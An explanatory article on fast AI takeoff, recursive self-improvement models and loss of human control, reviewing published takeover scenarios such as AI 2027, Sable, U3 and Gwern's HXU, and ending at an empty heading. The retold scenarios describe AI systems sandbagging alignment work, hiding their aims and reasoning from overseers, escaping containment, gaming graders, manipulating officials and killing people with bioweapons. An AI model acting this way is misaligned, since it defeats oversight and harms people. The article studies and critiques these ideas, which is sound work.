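# Fast AI takeoff and loss of control: the scenarios and the case against them

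## What is a fast AI takeoff, and how is it supposed to end human control?

A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in months or less, too quickly for governments, companies and the public to respond one step at a time. The end point is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect such systems to cause a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. Others accept that AI may improve very fast but deny that loss of control would follow.

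The argument that connects the two has five steps:

1. AI progress continues at its present exponential pace.
2. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
3. Better AI does better research, which yields still better AI, and this loop accelerates.
4. The systems that come out of the loop have aims of their own, and they leave the bounds that their developers set.
5. Those systems gain enough power to remake the world without human consent.

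Each step can happen without leading to the next. AI could keep improving exponentially but still need people to judge which research questions deserve attention. AI could also do all the research without progress accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built economic models in which full automation causes no explosion if new ideas become harder to find, or if computing power or data run short. They add that AI might get better at the narrow tasks of AI research but hardly better at other work in the economy. If self-improvement did produce broadly superhuman systems, they might be obedient. A disobedient system might lack the machines, money or human help it would need to do much.

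All five steps together are therefore less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance if the earlier steps hold should give all five together about a 33% chance. That figure covers only this route to loss of control. An AI with aims of its own could also gain power during a slow takeoff, so a slow takeoff would not remove the risk.

### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good described the accelerating loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would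 build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean his prediction as a warning. He raised control only as a condition, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to drive "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that nobody could keep it locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would experience almost two years for every minute of theirs, enough time to devise advice that seemed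 helpful but would also set the prisoner free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

The prison analogy is weaker than it seems, because Vinge simply assumes the difference in speed, and a prisoner who has little information about the outside doesn't get more by thinking faster. Vinge also doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He thought a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would probably never arrive at a human insight. His argument about competition doesn't assume a difference in speed, and it has held up better.

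Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, popularised the name "recursive self-improvement" for the loop from 2001 and may have coined it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises his meaning as improvement that raises a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at a given task. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term much more widely, for any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do nearly all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. Ord's usage is helpful because it leaves open whether an explosion follows. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a property of certain equations. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real systems to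 do that, and the phrase usually means only a very rapid rise driven by the loop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, he argued that the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and talent. Later the system would reach "crossover", after which its own work would drive most of its further improvement. Difficulty might meanwhile fall, since a human-level machine could read the whole internet quickly, or its owners could buy it much more hardware. Bostrom concluded that superintelligence would probably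 follow human-level AI within years at most, though he did not rule out decades.

The person who wrote the notes did not find this convincing, because they thought it assumed, without saying so, that growth before crossover is already explosive or that crossover is close. Even a successful technology company like Google can be far from crossover. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and that its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is negligible feedback. The example applies less to a company whose product can do research, since such a product affects far more than 0.5% of the staff's day, though how much more would have to be measured.

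Another objection in the same discussion is that if reading the internet and adding hardware are easy ways to improve an AI, developers will have used them long before the AI reaches human level. Developers of large language models have since done this, training on web text and buying enormous amounts of hardware while their systems were still far below human level at most tasks. Because these two sources of a sudden jump are already in use, the case for a fast takeoff rests more heavily on the loop itself.

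### One project or the whole economy?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the loop with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. Both men expected enormous change, but they disagreed about whether one project would race ahead of everyone else or the change would spread across the whole economy. According to Haggstrom (2013), Yudkowsky took seriously a spiral in which an AI becomes able to take over the world within weeks or even hours, while Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software, and the cheap copies to transform the labour market and then everything else.

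Hanson approached the question by imagining a firm, UberTool, that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he and his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But they displaced almost nobody, lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users, and that a small team of AI minds would need them too.

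Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. A better computer mouse doesn't change its user's brain, but an AI that improves AI design changes the system doing the designing. In his view, this is why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's laboratory did not.

Their exchange also identified conditions that determine how far a winner can pull ahead. A lead grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices and when each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks when information leaks to competitors, when everyone builds to shared standards, and when firms need one another's products. Hanson observed that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry spread with far less inequality between leaders and followers. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder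 to contain.

This dispute matters for the last of the five steps. A local takeoff could give one system, or the company that owns it, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. If growth spreads through the economy, a takeover by one system becomes much harder, though humans might still lose control to many systems together.

Hanson's forecast of copied brains now looks unlikely, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has taken over from Hanson in defending the gradualist position, though he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Hanson's points about leaks and small insights do not depend on copied brains, and remain among the better reasons to doubt a takeover by a single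 project.

### How fast is "fast"?

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Others draw the lines differently. For example, *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a "soft" takeoff, the counterpart of a slow one, as self-improvement over years or decades. A five-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but soft by LessWrong's.

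In 2018 Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require deciding when a machine has reached human level. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, generalised the rule and looked for cases in which the world economy doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times that number. This appears to have happened only in prehistory and the earliest civilisations. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The records for those periods are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, but not entirely unprecedented.

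"Slow" in this sense can still be alarming. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching total human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year begins, AI produces only about 1% of what humans do. Over those four years, world output almost doubles from AI alone, and ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI's share of the economy grows from about 1% to three quarters in five years.

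Christiano's test is also limited because it measures the economy, and new technology takes time to spread through firms. A laboratory could have a superhuman system before the growth figures changed.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson defined takeoff speed by AI's abilities, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His model estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay. Even without a sudden jump, AI would advance faster than most legislatures work.

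Most scenarios that people now call fast, including AI 2027, run over months. Bostrom would have called them moderate, and objections to faster takeoffs may not apply to them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses a rise from subhuman to superhuman AI within hours or days as absurd, because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. This is a reasonable objection to a takeoff that fast, but a weak one to a takeoff of six or twelve months, which leaves time for experiments, training new models and many ordinary delays.

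### From speed to lost control

Ord gives four reasons why a fast takeoff could make human control harder to keep, though speed alone does not take decisions away from people. AI capabilities might outrun safety research and public deliberation. A single AI with the wrong aims might corrupt every AI it helps build. Larger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. And a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in ability, which favours a winner-takes-all outcome. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that human institutions work on longer timescales and would have little room for trial and error. These considerations all concern how well people could respond to a dangerous system. The claim that the system would have aims of its own needs a separate argument.

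People often conflate three meanings of "exceeding intended limits". The phrase can refer to AI abilities that nobody forecast, a containment failure in which a system acts outside technical limits such as a closed test environment, or a lasting loss of control.

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and the model turns out to be able to find security flaws. During a test, it uses one of those flaws to reach the open internet and look up an answer. An engineer notices the traffic, ends the run, cancels the model's passwords and fixes the flaw. The model has shown an unforeseen ability and broken containment, but people can still correct, stop and replace it. For this to become loss of control, the model would have to keep running somewhere people could not reach, resist their attempts to shut it down, and have enough influence for its survival to shape their future. A containment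 failure like those of 2026 is evidence about the fourth step of the argument, but how much evidence it gives about the fifth depends on the details of the case.

Humans could also lose control without any AI escaping. Zvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who nominally hold control but cannot exercise it in practice have already lost it. For example, a government might hand its power grid and army to AI systems that stay within their technical limits, then discover years later that nobody is left who can run either without them.

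## What happens in the takeover scenarios?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of an AI takeover. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research and builds an AI system. The system takes over the world without escaping, largely with human permission. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025. The story's five writers worked forward from the present, asking at each point what would happen next. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

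*AI 2027* is named for the year its five authors thought most likely for human-level AI. Their median estimates were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, one of the five, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure AI's contribution by how much faster OpenBrain finds better algorithms for turning computing power into ability. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time experiments take to run.

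| Model | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times, later 2 times |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 in June and 25 in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Not stated |

These multipliers are much smaller than the size of the AI workforce would suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the writers equate with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research limit the pace. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because about half of it comes from adding hardware, which continues at its usual rate. A tenfold multiplier on algorithmic progress therefore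 makes AI as a whole advance about five times as fast.

Agent-1 writes good code but needs close management, and OpenBrain sells it to the public. From Agent-2 onwards, the company keeps its best model to itself. Agent-2 runs experiments almost as well as the top human engineers, but three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists are still better at deciding which experiments are worth running. Agent-3 is better than any human at coding. It reasons in long strings of numbers instead of English, so people can no longer read its reasoning. By June, most of the human staff have nothing useful to add. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and its 300,000 copies make a year's algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after AI overtook the best coders. The writers think the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower,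 so they could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

The United States is also in a race with China, whose leading AI company, DeepCent, has far fewer chips than its American rivals. In 2026 the Chinese government begins to pool the country's AI research, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. They expect only one chance, so they wait for a better model than Agent-1 and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the transfer too late to stop it. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain.

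In September the safety team finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some tasks in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Noise normally makes a system worse, so the copies seem to have been doing this work badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover. The team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and use Agent-3 to design a more transparent replacement. Less worried colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive, which is true, and that a pause could give DeepCent the lead. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an oversight committee with OpenBrain's managers, and the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings, one for each result.

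### The two endings

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to gather power for Agent-4 instead of following OpenBrain's rules. Agent-5 earns the trust of executives, officials and generals by being extremely useful to them. It uses ordinary lobbying and office politics, but does both better than any human. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could plausibly keep control.

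During 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems each convince their own side that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments create special economic zones in which AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace by replacing their rival AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1. The two AIs have designed it to serve their own aims, though officials believe it will serve everybody. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, considers this outcome far from assured in *My response to AI 2027* (2025).

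In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, which makes it hard for them to coordinate their lies. Researchers question isolated copies about the same work, catch them in contradictions and shut Agent-4 down. They then build Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the President protects OpenBrain's lead by giving it most of its American rivals' computing power. By January 2028 Safer-2 has the aims its developers intended, and in April Safer-4 is superintelligent. In July it negotiates a treaty with DeepCent's newest AI, which secretly betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under American control. The ending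 leaves open whether the small committee in charge of the AI ever gives up its power.

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend either path, and they call the slowdown's technical assumptions optimistic. The slowdown ending, the happier of the two, also depends on Agent-4 doing nothing while the committee decides to lock its memory, even though Agent-5 easily manipulates the same committee in the other ending. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 finds out.

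### Sable, U3 and Clippy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a shorter story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable, which has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons mostly in a form people cannot read. Sable copies itself out of Galvanic's computers, acquires money and hardware, and hides. It later releases a virus that causes cancer, and people searching for treatments give AI systems more computing power and more control of the economy. Sable makes itself superintelligent only near the end, and then everyone dies.

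*Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that the authors wanted an especially slow and comprehensible case, and that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. AI in Context's video retelling left out the long-term memory and the gains from running on many machines. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger.

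*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is closer to the OpenBrain story. Joshua Clymer is a safety researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. His story begins in early 2025, when an AI company uses a self-improvement loop to train a model called U3. U3 automates the company's research while pretending to share the company's aims. Staff worry that they cannot read its thoughts, but they carry on because they are competing with other companies and countries. Once it is superintelligent, U3 secretly takes control of the company's computers and spreads beyond them. It engineers a war between the United States and China, releases biological weapons, and confines the few survivors.

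An earlier story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, describes a much faster takeover. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote it in 2022 to show how a very sudden takeoff could happen using only machine-learning methods that already existed. According to *Clippy²*, a forum post about the story, countries in the story have adopted safety rules after an AI accident, but competition keeps research going. During training, an AI called HXU comes to suspect that it may be "Clippy", the sort of AI that would earn almost unlimited reward by taking over the world. It thinks this is unlikely, but acts on the possibility because the reward would be so large. HXU escapes by copying itself to other computers and hacking still more of them. The first section is headed "1 Second", and the story is still on its first day several sections later, but humanity is dead by the end.

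### Which steps do the authors argue for?

The table compares the four stories at each of the five steps of the takeover argument. "Argued" means the authors give reasons outside the plot, and "plot" means the event happens because the story needs it.

| Step | *AI 2027* (race ending) | Sable | Clymer | Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Progress continues | Argued from trends | Plot: a new kind of model | Assumed from current trends | Assumed, with methods known in 2022 |
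| 2. AI does AI research | Argued | Hardly needed | Plot | Hardly needed |
| 3. The loop accelerates | Argued | Plot, and only near the end | Plot | Plot: one sudden jump in training |
| 4. The system has its own aims and leaves its bounds | Partly argued; it stays in the data centre at first | Aims argued in the rest of the book; escape is plot | Plot: hidden aims, secret control | Plot: it acts on a guess about what it is |
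| 5. It gains power over the world | Mostly plot: lobbying, robots, a false treaty | Mostly plot: money, a virus, dependence on AI | Plot: war and biological weapons | Plot: hacking |
| Ending | Almost everyone dead in mid-2030 | Everyone dead | A few survivors in confinement | Humanity gone |

*AI 2027* comes with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that this research turns it from a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate. The support is uneven, however. The writers could forecast coding ability by extending a measured trend, in which the length of tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every seven months and then every four. They acknowledge that researchers have no consensus on AI goals, and they picked one hypothesis because the story needed one. They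 compare predicting events after October 2027 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also give no argument that the committee would vote 6–4 to continue, although the other ending would have followed if two of the six had voted differently.

Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that a superhuman system would have harmful aims and that people would lose to it. The particular route to superintelligence matters little to them. A reader who finds the virus implausible has therefore not refuted their argument, though the virus doesn't support it either.

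Clymer and Gwern do not support their plots with a comparable body of argument. Gwern cites many pieces of real machine-learning research, but these do not explain why a single training run should suddenly overtake everything else. If the methods are known and computing power is plentiful, other systems nearly as capable should already exist, and some of them should have caused trouble or helped stop HXU.

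### What the plots have in common

In both *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, a company secretly uses its best model for research, competition silences people with doubts, and the model hides its aims until nobody can stop it. Sable and Gwern's HXU also conceal what they are doing. In Gwern's story, competitive pressure keeps research going despite the rules, but secret use inside a laboratory matters less because HXU moves too fast to need it.

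Each of these elements removes something that would otherwise end the story early. The company keeps the model secret, which prevents outside experts from noticing that it is dangerous. A rival is only two months behind, which gives managers who learn of the danger a reason to keep the model running. The model thinks in a form that nobody can read, so its reasoning doesn't give it away. *AI 2027* acknowledges how much depends on this last condition. It says that if the AIs that first automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its story would be more optimistic. Readers can therefore judge the plot by watching whether its conditions hold, and several of them are choices that companies and governments make.

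The final seizure of power in AI 2027 is also less sudden than it looks. Consensus-1 kills most people within hours, but by then AI has spent more than two years acquiring factories, weapons and political influence, nearly all of it with official approval. The characters are shocked to discover that they lost control long before. The takeover in Gwern's story is sudden throughout, so it depends far more on what software can do without factories, money or human help.

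Agreement among the stories is weak evidence that they are right. Their writers belong to a small community and read one another's work, and writers who share assumptions tend to produce similar plots. Thomas Larsen, for example, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to do research at Yudkowsky's institute.

### Scenarios that branch elsewhere

Other scenarios start from much the same present but end differently. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote five that vary in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control it. In "The Plateau", useful training data runs short, and models in 2026 still make basic reasoning mistakes. AI agents learn to fool the automated checkers that grade their work instead of learning to do the work properly, which leaves them mediocre. In *AI 2027*, nearly the same flaw, training that rewards whatever looks good to the grader,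 produces a brilliant system with the wrong aims. Fooling a grader could have either result, depending on how well the training also teaches real skills. Progress did not stall in 2026, so a plateau would now have to begin later and at a higher level.

The AI Futures Project also changed its own plot in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals only one month behind it, because several companies were competing closely for the lead at the start of 2026. The new story also departs from the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain discovers Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Close rivals make it harder for one system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but they also give each company more reason to ignore warnings.

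AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action called "Plan A". In its scenario, the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal between them that bans runaway intelligence explosions and includes checks on compliance. The countries use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread AI's power widely and keep the changes reversible. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Alexander calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though the AI Futures Project thinks it plausible enough to aim for.

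Plan A accepts that AI could do AI research in an accelerating loop, but in this scenario governments stop the loop before it speeds up. The race ending of *AI 2027* includes a similar chance to stop. In November 2027, the Chinese leader offers major concessions in exchange for a pause and most Americans want to negotiate, but the President refuses because he thinks his side is winning. The two scenarios differ because of a political decision, which no measurement of AI progress can predict. None of these scenarios covers gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence without any AI plotting against them.

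### Are these stories science fiction?

A common objection is that the plots come from science fiction. Artificial workers exterminate humanity in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, long before anyone had evidence about how AI systems behave. People who have met this plot many times may find it believable regardless of how likely it is. Skilled writing also makes it more believable, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Alexander rewrote their material in an engaging style and that "the fun parts of the story are his".

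*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* makes a narrower complaint, that an arms race with a Chinese company drives most of the plot and implies that it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first. The race does drive most of the plot, but that implication fits poorly with the race ending, in which America keeps its lead and Americans die with everyone else. The complaint is more damaging if it is about what causes the disaster, because without the race OpenBrain's leaders would have had little reason to ignore their safety team.

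Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that claims about the future are usually too vague to check, and that a story with dates and numbers lets people see later who was right. For example, they predicted that in mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. According to a comment in *SE Gyges’ response to AI 2027*, the best score that August was 60%. They also found that writing out each event forced them to think harder, because they had to describe how an AI system could win instead of asserting that a clever enough one would find a way. This gave critics something specific to attack. They point out that the American military simulates wars over Taiwan for similar reasons.

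This is a good defence of the first part of the story. If coding agents improve on schedule, that is evidence for the first step and perhaps the second. It is hardly evidence that a system like Agent-4 would plot against its makers, or that a later one would release biological weapons in 2030, which are the events people have in mind when they call the story science fiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and they admit in the preface to one edition that "much of this is guesswork". The detail in the story also makes it easier to imagine without making it more likely.

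The Sable story is harder to test because it is presented as one route among many, so showing that this route is blocked would not change the overall conclusion. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests some changes that would make the world a little safer, such as laboratories checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences and much better computer security, which would leave AI systems fewer places to hide.

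Science fiction could also affect the AI systems themselves. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about machines that turn on their makers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that this is why fictional tropes sometimes appear in the behaviour of real AI. Gwern built his plot around a similar idea. If this is right, the takeover plot's resemblance to science fiction is a weaker reason to doubt it. Researchers can test the suggestion by changing which stories a model learns from and observing how it behaves.

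## Can AI that improves AI produce runaway growth?

Runaway growth is mathematically possible, but only if each improvement helps researchers, human or artificial, to find the next one by enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find. Economists usually study this balance with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI technology, which in most models means the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. The term dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising, and the constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback, because doubling A multiplies that rate by 2^r.

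If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth.

If k is 1, A starts at 1, and t is measured in years, the solutions are (1 + 0.2t)^5 for r = 0.8, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5 for r = 1.2.

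| Years | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The fastest case is only 23% ahead of the slowest after one year, but 165 times as far along after four. In reality, something would stop the growth before year five, but the equation could still describe the years before that. Ord compares this to using an exponential curve for the early part of a process that later levels off.

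### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to work out r starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, because some of them make the same discoveries or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. AI researchers have already used some of the easiest ideas, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and can't get the same gains from them again.

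With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows down. According to Jones, technology has still grown exponentially because the number of people has grown too.

AI could replace that slow growth in population with something much faster. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the work that AI does with each unit of it, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives:

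dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β. Better AI adds λ to the exponent because it enlarges the AI workforce, while the growing difficulty of research subtracts β. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β, because r is then above 1. For example, if λ = 0.6, growth runs away when β = 0.5 (r = 1.1) but not when β = 0.8 (r = 0.8).

Computing power appears only in the part of the equation that corresponds to k, so a company that buys more chips makes progress faster without changing r. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found the same in a different model, where extra money, chips or researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Very fast progress alone is therefore not evidence of a runaway.

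The step L = CA is also the model's weakest point as a picture of superintelligence, because it adds AI workers without making them more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its own intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more doubtful about counting copies, because even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. Ord's lower bound makes sense only once each copy is good enough to do the research.

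### How large are the returns?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. They concluded that progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1. This is the same condition as before, because the exponent 1 + λ − β and the ratio λ/β are both above 1 when λ is larger than β.

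The ratio λ/β is easier to measure than the exponent. In Jones's model, A grows at the rate δL^λA^(−β). If that rate has been steady over some period, the extra researchers must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio, which economists call the returns to research, is therefore the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Several papers also use the letter r for the returns, which is confusing because the returns and the exponent are different numbers. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give returns of 1.2 and an exponent of 1.1.

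*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a new estimate alongside published ones. One of these comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's work.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None | 1 to 4 |
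| Earlier estimate listed by Tadepalli | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also reuse much of the same data, so they aren't independent.

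Davidson and Houlden's figure shows how much judgement goes into a number of this kind. In the best data they could find, the efficiency of training computer-vision systems doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then made five adjustments:

1. More efficient training also produces more capable models, which raises the figure to 2.8.
2. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to 4.
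3. Computing power for experiments would stop growing, which lowers it to 3.
4. Researchers could no longer pick up easy gains each time the hardware got bigger, which lowers it to 1.7.
5. Returns will probably worsen as software matures, which lowers it to 1.2.

The adjustments almost triple the starting figure, then reduce it to slightly below its original value. Leaving out any one of the last three would put the result well above the threshold, while leaving out the first would put it below. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is 1.2 divided and multiplied by three, not a statistical margin of error.

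Ho and Whitfill identify problems in the data behind the estimates. One of their methods measures research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. But language models also rely on discoveries from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. If research in those fields has grown more slowly than research on language processing, the true returns are higher than the estimate. Their other method uses OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025, and their figures give returns of about 0.96.

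They also doubt that Jones's equation applies when research effort grows this fast. He designed it for a whole economy in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but an AI workforce might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

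### How quickly can the loop turn?

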